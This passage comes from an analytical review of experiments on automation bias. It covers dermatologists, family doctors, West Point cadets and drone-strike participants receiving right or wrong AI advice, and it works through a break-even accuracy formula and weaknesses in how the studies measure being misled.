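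The experiment is only moderate evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. Everyone saw the bare predictions first and the explanations second, so some of the gain could have come from practice. In an earlier version of the paper, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) report that the dermatologists' diagnoses matched the program's 644 times out of 753 with bare predictions and 658 times with explanations. Agreeing slightly more often with an accurate program would raise the dermatologists' accuracy even if they had become no better at spotting its errors. The researchers did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions. In a previous experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), the same group found that explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting but did not significantly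 improve their accuracy.

Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined the screen more closely when they disagreed with the program. When the program gave only a prediction, their gaze stopped at an average of 14.2 points if they agreed and 19.6 if they disagreed. When it also gave an explanation, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. So dermatologists do not simply dismiss a prediction they reject. However, the lesions they disagreed with the program about may have been harder to diagnose, which would have held their attention anyway, and the eye movements can't show whether the extra looking led to better decisions.

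Dermatologists' experience was not visibly related to how much they gained from explanations (the correlation was −0.08 among the 61 dermatologists in that analysis). More experienced dermatologists needed fewer glances, particularly in the part of the study that used a dedicated eye tracker rather than a webcam.

### Seeing the advice before judging

People might lean more on a program if they see its answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues could test this because they had assigned half their participants to see the advice together with the image. Those participants then judged the image again with the advice hidden, so both groups answered twice.

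The order made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Lay people who judged first ended up half a point more accurate than those who saw the advice first, while physicians who judged first were two points less accurate. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for physicians is wide enough to allow for a real difference of several points in either direction.

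Lay people seemed to defer more when they saw the advice first. After adjustment, the proportion of deferential participants was 7 to 10 percentage points higher with advice first for each of the four forms. None of the four differences was significant on its own, but they came from separate groups of people and were all in the same direction, so together they are fairly good evidence that order mattered. The flaw in the measure matters less here, because participants were randomly assigned to see the advice first or later, and the two groups should have been about equally skilled.

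The evidence is weak for physicians. The adjusted difference was close to zero for bare predictions and 12 points for the language model's explanations, and even the larger difference could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI's article nevertheless describes clinicians who saw the advice first as noticeably more likely to defer to it. The preprint's abstract states that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the program was wrong, a stronger claim than these results support.

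People who saw the advice first deferred to it more without becoming less accurate, most likely because they accepted more of the right suggestions as well as more of the wrong ones. The program was right about 80% of the time, so the benefit would have made up for the harm. Showing the advice first would be riskier with a less accurate program.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the program's. The researchers suggest in Zewe's article that the program could then point out other conditions to consider. This should preserve more independent judgement, with little loss of accuracy if the results hold. It may also preserve some mistakes, as it did among the German dermatologists.

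### Telling doctors how accurate the program is

Telling people that a program is inaccurate might also help protect them from its bad advice. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 83 doctors training to become general practitioners. The trainees classified 50 photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, first alone and then with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI tool. The researchers told them that the tool was more accurate for one block of images and less accurate for the other. The researchers had made up the suggestions themselves, and these were equally accurate in both blocks.

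The information had no detectable effect on how much the trainees relied on the suggestions or on how accurate they became. Under both descriptions, their odds of a right answer rose by about a third, which would take someone from 70% accuracy to about 76%. Their final accuracy was also slightly higher than that of the suggestions alone.

The description of the tool did affect the trainees' confidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rose from 6.81 to 7.05 when they believed the tool was good, but only to 6.89 when they believed it was poor, and that smaller rise could be chance. The change is small, but the trainees had no good reason for it, since the advice was no better in one block than in the other. A doctor who feels surer of a diagnosis may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

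These results suggest that warning trainees about a program's accuracy would do little to stop them from following its errors. Similarly, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the stated source of advice made no visible difference to dermatologists. A stronger warning might work better, as might direct experience of the program's mistakes, which the doctors in the experiment by Groh and colleagues gained by seeing the right answer each time.

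The trainees could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their odds of switching to the tool's answer were about twice as high when it was right as when it was wrong (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.2). If they accepted 15% of the wrong suggestions, for instance, they would have accepted about 26% of the right ones. By a similar count, they did better than the German dermatologists, despite having less experience of skin disease. But they also had a simpler choice, between malignant and benign, with no sliding scale on which a count of switches could miss partial changes of mind.

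## Whether experience protects against wrong advice

The experiments on skin diagnosis seem to support three different conclusions about experience and wrong advice. Tschandl and colleagues found that altered AI predictions misled clinicians at every level of experience. Küper and colleagues found that experienced dermatologists resisted wrong advice slightly better than junior ones, and Xu and colleagues concluded that family doctors were hardly swayed by it. Xu and colleagues also interpret the same earlier study in two ways, citing it in their introduction as evidence that medical experience makes little difference and in their discussion as evidence that experts use AI better. Much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from measuring harm in different ways.

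### Break-even accuracy

Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. When it is right, its advice raises a person's accuracy by *g* percentage points, and when it is wrong, its advice lowers that accuracy by *l* points. Over many cases, the net change in accuracy is:

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

The gains and losses cancel when *a* equals *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*), which is the break-even accuracy.

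The results for lay people in the melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues can be used to check the formula. The program was right about 83.3% of their images. A prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. The formula gives a net gain of 4.7 points, and Xu and colleagues measured 4.8. The break-even accuracy, at which the gains and losses cancel out, is 14.6 ÷ (8.6 + 14.6), or 63%.

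Both *g* and *l* depend on how good the person already is. Right advice can help only if the person's first judgement was wrong, and wrong advice can do harm only if it was right. Let *h* be the accuracy of the first judgement, *r* the share of wrong answers that right advice corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that the person abandons for wrong advice. Then:

- *g* = (1 − *h*) × *r*
- *l* = *h* × *s*

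Here *r* is the relative AI reliance described earlier, and *s* is 100% minus relative self-reliance. The table gives worked examples for two hypothetical people, a novice and an expert who switches half as often.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (*h*) | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong answers corrected (*r*) | 40% | 20% |
| Right answers abandoned (*s*) | 40% | 20% |
| Gain when the machine is right (*g*) | 20 points | 4 points |
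| Loss when the machine is wrong (*l*) | 20 points | 16 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Final accuracy when the machine is wrong | 30% | 64% |

The expert is harder to sway than the novice, but a machine must be much more accurate to help the expert. A machine that is right 70% of the time would raise the novice's accuracy by 8 percentage points and lower the expert's by 2.

For both people, the break-even accuracy equals their own accuracy. This happens whenever *r* and *s* are equal, because the net change then simplifies to *r* × (*a* − *h*). Someone who switches equally often for good and bad advice is in effect adopting the machine's answer in a random share of their disagreements, which helps only if the machine is right more often than they are.

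The people who judged hotel reviews in Schemmer and colleagues' study came close to this case. They corrected 30% of their wrong answers and abandoned 28% of their right ones. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own, and the machine was right 50% of the time. The simplified formula predicts a loss of about 1.6 points for them, and their accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

If *r* and *s* differ, the calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The break-even odds are the person's own odds multiplied by *s* ÷ *r*. An expert who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and would have to accept right advice four times as readily as wrong advice to bring the break-even accuracy down to the novice's 50%. Accepting both kinds of advice less often, in equal proportion, does not lower it.

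### When the machine's errors fall on hard cases

The formulas for *g* and *l* assume that people are equally accurate on the cases the machine gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If they aren't, *g* depends on their accuracy when the machine is right, and *l* on their accuracy when it is wrong.

In the German study, the lesions with wrong advice were harder to diagnose, and the dermatologists' break-even accuracy was about 69%. Assuming they were equally accurate on lesions with right and wrong advice, at their overall rate of 64%, gives 72%, so the assumption changes the result only slightly in that study.

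Image difficulty can matter much more when the wrong advice comes from a real program's own errors. The dermatologists tested by Cino and colleagues were right on 66.2% of the images that five programs had classified correctly and 29.6% of those that all five had misclassified. Their majority diagnosis was not correct for any basal cell carcinoma in the misclassified set. If such dermatologists saw a program's advice and switched equally often on both kinds of image, the advice would break even, correcting as many diagnoses as it spoiled, at a program accuracy of about 47%. The program's mistakes would do little extra harm because the dermatologists would usually be wrong on those images anyway, but they would also seldom catch the mistakes.

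Difficult cases can also make advice look more harmful than it is. Discussing a study by Han and colleagues, apparently the Seoul trial, Cino and colleagues suggest that doctors may do badly on images a program misclassifies simply because the images are hard. In the Seoul trial, the trainees' accuracy dropped by 12.2% when the program's three leading diagnoses were all wrong. If that drop is measured from the trainees' own first diagnoses of the same patients, difficulty can't explain it, because those patients were just as hard to diagnose before the advice. If it is measured against other patients, difficulty could explain some or all of it.

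### Different measures, different rankings

Suppose researchers tested the novice and the expert from the table. If they measured how often each abandoned an answer, they would find the expert half as easy to mislead. If they measured the fall in accuracy, the expert would lose 16 points and the novice 20, a difference that a small study could easily miss. If they compared final accuracy on the cases with wrong advice, the expert would score far higher.

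All three results would be correct. The share of abandoned answers measures how people react to bad advice, and the fall in accuracy measures the harm from showing it to them. Final accuracy matters most for a patient whose lesion the program has misread, and experts can do well on it just because they start out more accurate.

Another measure in the experiments by Xu and colleagues ranks people differently again. It is the change in accuracy with right advice minus the change with wrong advice, which equals *g* + *l*. With bare predictions, this gap was 23 points for lay people and 35 for family doctors. By this measure the doctors were affected more, but nearly all of their 35 points came from gains with right advice, and wrong advice barely lowered their accuracy. The preprint's supplement nevertheless presents the 35-point gap as confirmation that wrong advice lowers physicians' performance.

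People who follow a machine's errors can also be the ones who benefit most from it. Among lay people, those who were wrong on both images that the program got wrong still gained 9.3 points over all twelve images, while the rest gained 3.8. The first group had started out much less accurate than the program, so deferring to it helped them on average.

### The floor under the family doctors' scores

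The family doctors' leading diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases before they saw any advice. Even if they had abandoned every right answer, their accuracy could have fallen by only about 11.5 percentage points, which is known as a floor effect.

The lay people provide a more realistic comparison. They abandoned about 21% of their right answers when a bare prediction was wrong. If the doctors had done the same, their accuracy would have fallen by 2.4 points. Xu and colleagues found changes of about two points at most, which fit doctors who resist wrong advice only slightly better than doctors who are misled as easily as lay people.

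The doctors also had very few right answers for wrong advice to overturn. About 77 of them made a first judgement before seeing the advice, and each saw two or three wrong suggestions, which gives around 190 first judgements. At 11.5% accuracy, only about 22 of these were right, compared with about 435 for the lay people and 569 for the German dermatologists. If the doctors had abandoned four or five right answers and corrected as many wrong ones on a second look, their accuracy would not have changed.

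The doctors were clearly willing to take the program's advice. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points overall, almost entirely because of right advice, which must therefore have added about 27 points and corrected about 31% of their wrong answers. For lay people, right advice corrected between 28% and 44%, depending on the form of the advice. The doctors may have been better at telling good suggestions from bad, but the experiment has too few right first answers to establish this.

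Other researchers have repeated the stronger claim. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to a language model's written reasoning, cites the experiment as showing that experienced physicians were more resilient to incorrect advice, but doesn't mention the 11.5%. The doctors in the experiment also averaged only six years in practice.

### How the experiments differ

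The table compares switching rates across the main experiments. The German figures are exact counts, while the others are rough estimates from changes in average accuracy. The Vienna estimate assumes that raters' initial accuracy was the same as in the main Vienna experiment.

| Participants | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Source of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
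| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 64% | 10% | 14% | Invented by the researchers |
| Raters of all levels (Tschandl and colleagues) | about 64% | about 26% | about 10% | Altered to a random diagnosis |
| Lay people, bare prediction (Xu and colleagues) | about 70% | about 28% | about 21% | The program's own errors |
| Family doctors (Xu and colleagues) | 11.5% | about 31% | too few to estimate | The program's own errors |

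The designs of the experiments probably matter more than their participants' experience. Despite their greater experience, the German dermatologists seem to have kept their right answers slightly less well than the Vienna raters, about four in ten of whom had used dermoscopy for less than a year. Within the German study, the part of the experience effect that works through lower trust is about 3 percentage points over thirty years, which is smaller than the differences between the experiments.

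The altered predictions in Vienna were random and sometimes absurd. Training should help clinicians recognise absurd suggestions, so random errors probably make experience look more protective than it would be against a real program's errors. The German dermatologists could choose only between benign and malignant, so an unlikely disease name could not alert them to a wrong suggestion.

About a sixth to a fifth of the advice was wrong in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and Küper and colleagues, so the frequency of errors is unlikely to explain why their results differ. It could still affect experts and novices differently, because experts can spot some errors unaided and become warier as a session goes on, while novices may need someone to tell them that the machine was wrong. Küper and colleagues revealed the errors only at the end. Groh and colleagues showed the right diagnosis after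 every image, which should have helped less experienced doctors catch up. In clinics, a biopsy exposes a false alarm, but doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that both they and the program consider harmless, so they learn less often about missed cancers.

The Vienna raters and the German dermatologists gave their own answers before they saw the program's. This order probably favours experts, because their first answers are more often right. Lay people deferred somewhat more when they saw the advice first, but the evidence on physicians is too weak to show whether they do the same. Both experiments may therefore understate how much a program sways experienced clinicians when they see its answer from the start.

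A beginner who guesses between melanoma and mole is right half the time, so wrong advice can lower their accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. The same beginner guessing among 445 skin diseases is almost never right, so wrong advice can barely lower their accuracy. Beginners therefore look easy to mislead in tasks with two answers and resistant in open-ended ones. With many possible answers, a person can also follow wrong advice without any effect on their score. For example, a Vienna rater who first mistook a melanoma for a mole and then switched to an altered AI prediction of dermatofibroma was wrong both times.

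The two studies measured experience differently. Küper and colleagues used years in dermatology, which did not correlate significantly with accuracy in their study, so any protection they found must have come mostly from attitude rather than greater skill. Tschandl and colleagues combined years of dermoscopy with frequency of use. They defined their three middle groups partly by how regularly people used dermoscopy, but the top group required only more than ten years of experience.

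Xu and colleagues compared professions as well as years of experience. Among the family doctors alone, no experience group differed significantly in deference from those with one to three years. Doctors with more than twenty years deferred an estimated 54 percentage points more, but the confidence interval ran from 9 points less to 116 points more, which is too wide to be useful. The analysis also adjusted for age, which rises with years of practice, so the separate effect of experience would have been hard to estimate even with more doctors.

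### The case that experience protects

The best evidence that experience protects against wrong advice is that, across different countries and tasks, more experienced clinicians changed their answers less often. In the German study, more experienced dermatologists kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Among the dermatologists tested by Vodrahalli and colleagues, those with more experience were less likely to adjust an answer. The Vienna experts changed their diagnoses only slightly more than half as often as the least experienced raters, and medical students deferred to the advice more than family doctors did on the same task, though both comparisons partly reflect skill.

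*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on radiologists reading mammograms. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Less switching can mean better judgement or just more caution. The German results suggest that much of it is caution, because the experienced dermatologists also rejected more of the right advice. The formula can estimate the part of this effect that works through trust. Over thirty years of experience, keeping 3% more of the right answers when the advice is wrong would add about 0.3 points to overall accuracy, while accepting 3 percentage points fewer of the useful corrections would subtract about 0.8. This kind of protection would therefore lower overall accuracy with a program that is right four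 times out of five.

Some evidence suggests that experienced clinicians are also better at judging when to accept advice. When the network's advice contradicted their diagnosis, the experts in the Vienna study changed their answer less often if they had answered quickly, and their quick answers were more often right. Clinicians who change their answer mainly when unsure will tend to drop wrong answers and keep right ones. The least experienced raters tended to switch to the network's answer even when they had answered quickly. But only 15 experts took part, and the network's advice in that experiment was mostly right.

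### The case that it does not

The argument that experience does not protect against wrong advice relies on changes in accuracy. Tschandl and colleagues found that altered AI predictions turned a gain in accuracy into a loss. Their chart shows that groups at every level of experience were susceptible, including experts, who should have found the random errors relatively easy to reject. Küper and colleagues found no significant difference between early-career and established dermatologists in how much the advice changed their overall accuracy.

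Neither result shows that experts follow wrong advice as readily as beginners. Experts start with more right answers, so when they lose the same number of points as beginners, they have abandoned a smaller share of those answers. The Vienna result for experts also comes from only 14 people, and the German comparison combines right and wrong advice.

Experience does not make clinicians immune to wrong advice. The German dermatologists had an average of 15.5 years in the field and still abandoned about one right answer in seven when the advice was wrong. Experienced clinicians probably abandon right answers somewhat less often than beginners, at least partly because they are more reluctant to follow a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

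Even the share of abandoned answers can obscure a difference between experts and beginners, because experts also diagnose harder lesions correctly. Suppose a beginner is right about 50 easy lesions out of 100, and an expert is right about the same 50 and another 30 hard ones. Each then receives wrong advice on every lesion they got right. The beginner abandons 10 of the 50 easy answers, or 20%. The expert abandons 5 of the easy answers and 11 of the hard ones, which is 16 out of 80, also 20%. The two seem equally easy to mislead, even though the expert abandoned half as many answers on the lesions that both diagnosed correctly.

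A fairer test would compare beginners and experts only on lesions that both groups had diagnosed correctly before receiving advice, and would use the kinds of errors that working programs make. It would need many more experts than the 14 in Vienna. It would also give correct advice on other lesions, so that researchers could distinguish better judgement from a general reluctance to change a diagnosis.

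## West Point cadets and false aircraft identifications

Kahn and colleagues compared West Point cadets with young members of the public. Their experiment is the closest in design to a reader study among military experiments on machine advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public participants. Whether their training was the reason is much less certain, because they were also far better at the task before receiving any advice.

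Disregarding correct automated identifications and relying on wrong ones have both killed people in air defence. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study with the same task, cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to both accidents, as did the practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

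### The task

Participants told friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They all first practised on five aircraft, with no time limit and nothing hidden, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The cadets then judged ten more aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In the first five rounds, the researchers obscured parts of the aircraft but left enough visible for a careful person to identify it. In the last five, they could hide one of the three features completely, so some aircraft were impossible to identify with certainty.

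After each first judgement, participants received a suggestion from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. They chose the source, the description and the correctness of the advice at random, so about half of the advice was wrong regardless of how they described the adviser. Participants then saw a reminder of their first answer and gave a final one.

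In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and couldn't revise their answer. Kahn and colleagues therefore can't tell how many answers people would have changed just by thinking again. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who reconsidered and changed their answer after contrary advice would appear to have followed it.

The cadets were all taking a compulsory introductory course on international relations. The course director emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey in May 2025 for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. The 702 members of the public came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

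### What the percentages are shares of

Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the aircraft. The last row of the table is an estimate from their figures.

| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 decisions) | 9.0% (143) | All decisions with AI advice, right or wrong |
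| Followed wrong advice, modelled | 8.3% | 18.2% | Decisions with wrong AI advice |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) | All decisions with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Right answers abandoned, estimated | about 11% | about 35% | Decisions with wrong AI advice and a right first judgement |

The percentages in the first row look low because their denominators include all 516 of the cadets' decisions with AI advice and all 1,592 of the public's. The advice was right in about half of those decisions, so it could not mislead anyone in them. The modelled rates count only decisions with wrong advice, which roughly doubles them. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, beliefs about AI and background in AI.

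The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times. The confidence interval for the modelled rate of following wrong advice is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. After adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 61% lower than the public's, with a plausible range of 19% to 81%.

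Even the modelled rates include cases in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, and so had no right answer to abandon. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first judgements in the timed rounds were about as accurate, the cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public about 35%. The cadets' advantage is larger on this measure than in the modelled rates because they started with more right answers and abandoned fewer.

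The figures for algorithm aversion are misleading. Kahn and colleagues describe them as rates of rejecting correct advice, and conclude that the cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept it. But only about half of the advice was correct, so the 44.4% of all decisions counted as aversion is nearly 90% of the decisions with correct advice. If all of these were rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong almost nine times in ten, on a task where they had just scored 77%. The count must include people who were right at first and kept their answer because the AI agreed with them.

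The practice scores give a rough estimate of the number of real rejections. In about 200 of the cadets' 229 cases, and about 410 of the public's 718, the person would have been right all along. That leaves about 30 real rejections among the cadets, or 6% of their decisions with AI advice, and about 300 among the public, or 19%. The cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, they may well have accepted correct advice more readily than the public did. Kahn and colleagues had predicted this but believed that their results contradicted it.

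Their claim that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups comes from the same count, so it is equally doubtful.

### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and their exposure to AI probably explain why they followed wrong advice less often. All West Point cadets study warfighting and learn the basics of AI, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. On a short test of AI knowledge, the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public.

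The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove this explanation. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment allows, because the researchers did not train anybody to handle AI advice. They compared two existing groups that differed in many ways, and being a West Point cadet was their only measure of military training.

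One of those differences is the gap in practice scores. The public scored only 52% on a task where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, even though they had no time limit and could see every feature. Many of them either did not understand the task or did not try hard. They were answering a survey, while the cadets were responding to a request from the director of their course. A difference in effort could explain both the practice scores and the readiness to follow wrong advice, because someone who has guessed has no reason to stick to the guess.

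The break-even formula gives another reason for caution. Someone who is right 52% of the time can gain by deferring to almost any adviser better than chance, while someone who is right 77% of the time needs a much better one. Participants did not know that the AI was right only half the time. If the young people in the public sample realised how badly they were doing, switching more often was sensible and not a sign of poor judgement about AI.

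In the statistical model, however, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. Skill could still protect people without showing up in this model. As in the clinical studies, more skilled people start with more right answers, so they can lose as many as less skilled people even if they give up a smaller share. The practice score is also a crude measure of skill because it is based on only five aircraft, so one lucky guess raises it by 20 points.

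The AI training that Kahn and colleagues emphasise has the same problem. In their model, neither a person's background in AI nor their beliefs about it predicted who followed wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people who knew more should have made fewer of these errors, unless the survey questions did not measure the kind of knowledge that matters.

The best support for the training explanation is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public's answers. West Point tries to teach its cadets to match their confidence in a system to the evidence that it works. This habit could not make them more accurate in the experiment, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often, but it would usually help with real equipment.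 Neither group clearly distinguished between the AI and the human analyst, so much of what the experiment measured may be willingness to take advice from anyone rather than automation bias.

(The article contains two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. The tables are probably right, because Horowitz and Kahn also report 23% for their full sample. The effect of the descriptions appears only in the text, as 8.5% against 4.6% for the cadets, so the ratio is more dependable than the percentages.)

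The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is reasonable for the first judgement, but less so for the decision to accept advice from an AI. Between 2022 and 2025 many people used chatbots for the first time and saw them make mistakes. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public agreement led by 26.6 points. The cadets may have learned that scepticism at West Point, or the wider public may have become more sceptical over the same three years.

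The public sample also spans nine countries, including China, Russia and Japan, and the model's listed adjustments do not include country. American students surveyed in 2025 through one of their own courses would have been a much better comparison group.

Even if training explains the gap, the result is little evidence about the effect of experience. The cadets averaged 22.8 years old and had not yet served as officers, and the aircraft task was new to everyone. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Results from serving personnel may differ. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes an abstract describing experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias.

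### Knowing about AI and knowing the task

Horowitz and Kahn had already tested whether familiarity with AI changes how people treat its advice. Their 9,000 participants, about a thousand from each country, did the same aircraft task. The researchers scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or learned about AI, their programming experience, and whether they had used everyday applications and recognised which of them contain AI.

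People with a little background changed their answers most often. The researchers' model estimates that people with no background changed 20% of their answers after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the scale and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They suggest that people with no background distrust AI, people with some rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about the right amount.

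The percentages alone do not establish this, because they include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People at the top of the scale accepted even less advice than people at the bottom, yet the researchers call the top group balanced and the bottom group averse.

Whether the changes were correct is better evidence. Among people who had scored below 60% during practice, Horowitz and Kahn calculated the share of consequential switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one. It was about 50% for those with little background in AI, the same as switching at random, and nearly 70% for those with the most. So knowledge of AI, or something that goes with it such as education or attentiveness, may help weak performers choose which advice to accept.

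The fall at the top of the scale is less certain. The 16% is the fitted curve's value at a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9. At 0.9, the researchers' coefficients give a rate of about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. Few people scored close to 0.9, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31.

The curve also does not fit well with the explanation Kahn and colleagues suggest for the cadets' results, that the cadets had moved past the stage at which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The cadets' average score for background in AI was 0.41, and the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42. If the curve applied to them, they should have changed their answers more often than almost anyone, but they changed them much less. The comparison is rough because the later study weighted the parts of the score differently and gave credit for a technical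 degree. Before adjustment for other factors, the peak in the data came at a much lower score, near the sample's average of 0.22, which fits the researchers' suggestion better.

People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after advice from the AI, while those who got all five right changed 18%. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants knew how they had done, but it also measures ability. The highest scorers changed about 20% of their answers when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, while the lowest scorers showed no such difference. The cadets showed the same pattern as the high scorers, so their sensitivity to the description may have come from doing well at the task rather than from anything taught at West Point.

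Familiarity with AI and skill at the task would protect people in different ways. People who know how classifiers fail have a reason to be careful with every label, but to tell which labels are wrong, they also need to know the aircraft well enough to notice, for example, that the tail doesn't match the label. Neither study varied the two separately, for instance by giving some participants extra practice and others a lesson about AI, so the studies can't show which would help an operator more.

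### Random advice about drone strikes

Two experiments at the University of California, Merced show how far people may go along with a machine when they cannot check its answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants did not need military training.

In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each photograph marked the people there as enemies or civilians. Participants then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which one it had carried. They gave a first judgement, heard a robot agree or disagree, gave a final judgement and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction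 left by a drone strike so that they would take the decision seriously.

The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right. When it did, the students reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases and the online participants in 67.3%. When the robot agreed, they changed their answer only about 1% or 2% of the time, so very few of the reversals can have been spontaneous. The decision to fire or hold back changed about as often as the identification did.

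Participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. UC Merced (2024) reported this figure as a share of the people in the study, but most participants probably changed their minds in some rounds and not in others.

In the rounds where the robot disagreed, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online participants' fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Over all twelve rounds, the loss would be about half as large, or 9 and 12 percentage points. Judging from these figures, the students gave up roughly half of their right answers when the robot contradicted them, and the online group gave up around two-thirds.

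These people gave way more often than those in the aircraft experiments. The advice about aircraft contradicted the first judgement about half the time, so the overall rates of 14% and 23% mean that the cadets reversed about 28% of contradicted judgements and the young members of the public about 46%. (If the lower rates in the text of the article are correct, these figures would be about half as large.)

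A difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. In the easier aircraft rounds, people who doubted the advice could look at the wings and tail again. In the drone experiments the evidence was gone, and people had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's statement. On average they rated their confidence in their first judgement at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept that judgement when the robot disagreed had rated it at about 66, and those who changed it at about 50. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

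Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, because the robot's advice was worthless and the robot had warned participants that it could be wrong. But participants could not tell how bad the advice was, because they never learned whether an answer had been right, and a program built to process images could easily have been more accurate than their own memory. Their deference was not foolish given what they knew, but it would have done just as much harm. A real operator who receives no reliable report of what a strike hit would have the same difficulty discovering that a system is faulty.

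The robot's appearance made little difference. The students deferred as readily to a projected image as to a life-sized machine in the room. Online, the reversal rate was 65.1% with a plain device that displayed its verdict as text and 67.9% with a talking humanoid. Participants' initial judgement mattered more. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that the people in the photograph were civilians than a judgement that they were enemies, so they resisted wrong advice somewhat better when following it would have meant killing someone.

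The participants also reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones, even though they could not check either. Some knowledge of the answer therefore helped, as it seems to have done with the aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues did not test anyone with relevant expertise, and they say their task does not resemble real military identification. They recommend repeating the work with realistic decisions and with soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff.

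## Serving soldiers with target-detection aids and strike recommendations

Soldiers, drone operators and trainee officers have taken part in experiments with machine aids. These studies show how military personnel respond to imperfect advice, but they rarely compare people with more and less experience.

The studies also test two different decisions. Identifying a target has a right answer, as a diagnosis does. An officer deciding whether to approve a strike must also weigh the value of the target against the civilians who might die, so two officers can agree that a house belongs to an enemy commander and disagree about whether to bomb it.

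### Aids that highlight targets

The simulator studies of identification are older, published between 2017 and 2024. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers had to find human figures in a virtual environment, by day and by night, and identify them as friendly or hostile. For part of the time, a simulated aid highlighted the figures it detected. The highlight did not indicate whether a figure was friendly or hostile, but the researchers made the aid better at detecting hostile figures in some conditions and friendly figures in others.

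A highlight from a biased aid is evidence about whether a figure is hostile. Suppose the aid highlights 80 of 100 hostile figures and 40 of 100 friendly ones. Two-thirds of the highlighted figures are then hostile, so a soldier who wants to be right as often as possible should need less visual evidence to call a highlighted figure hostile.

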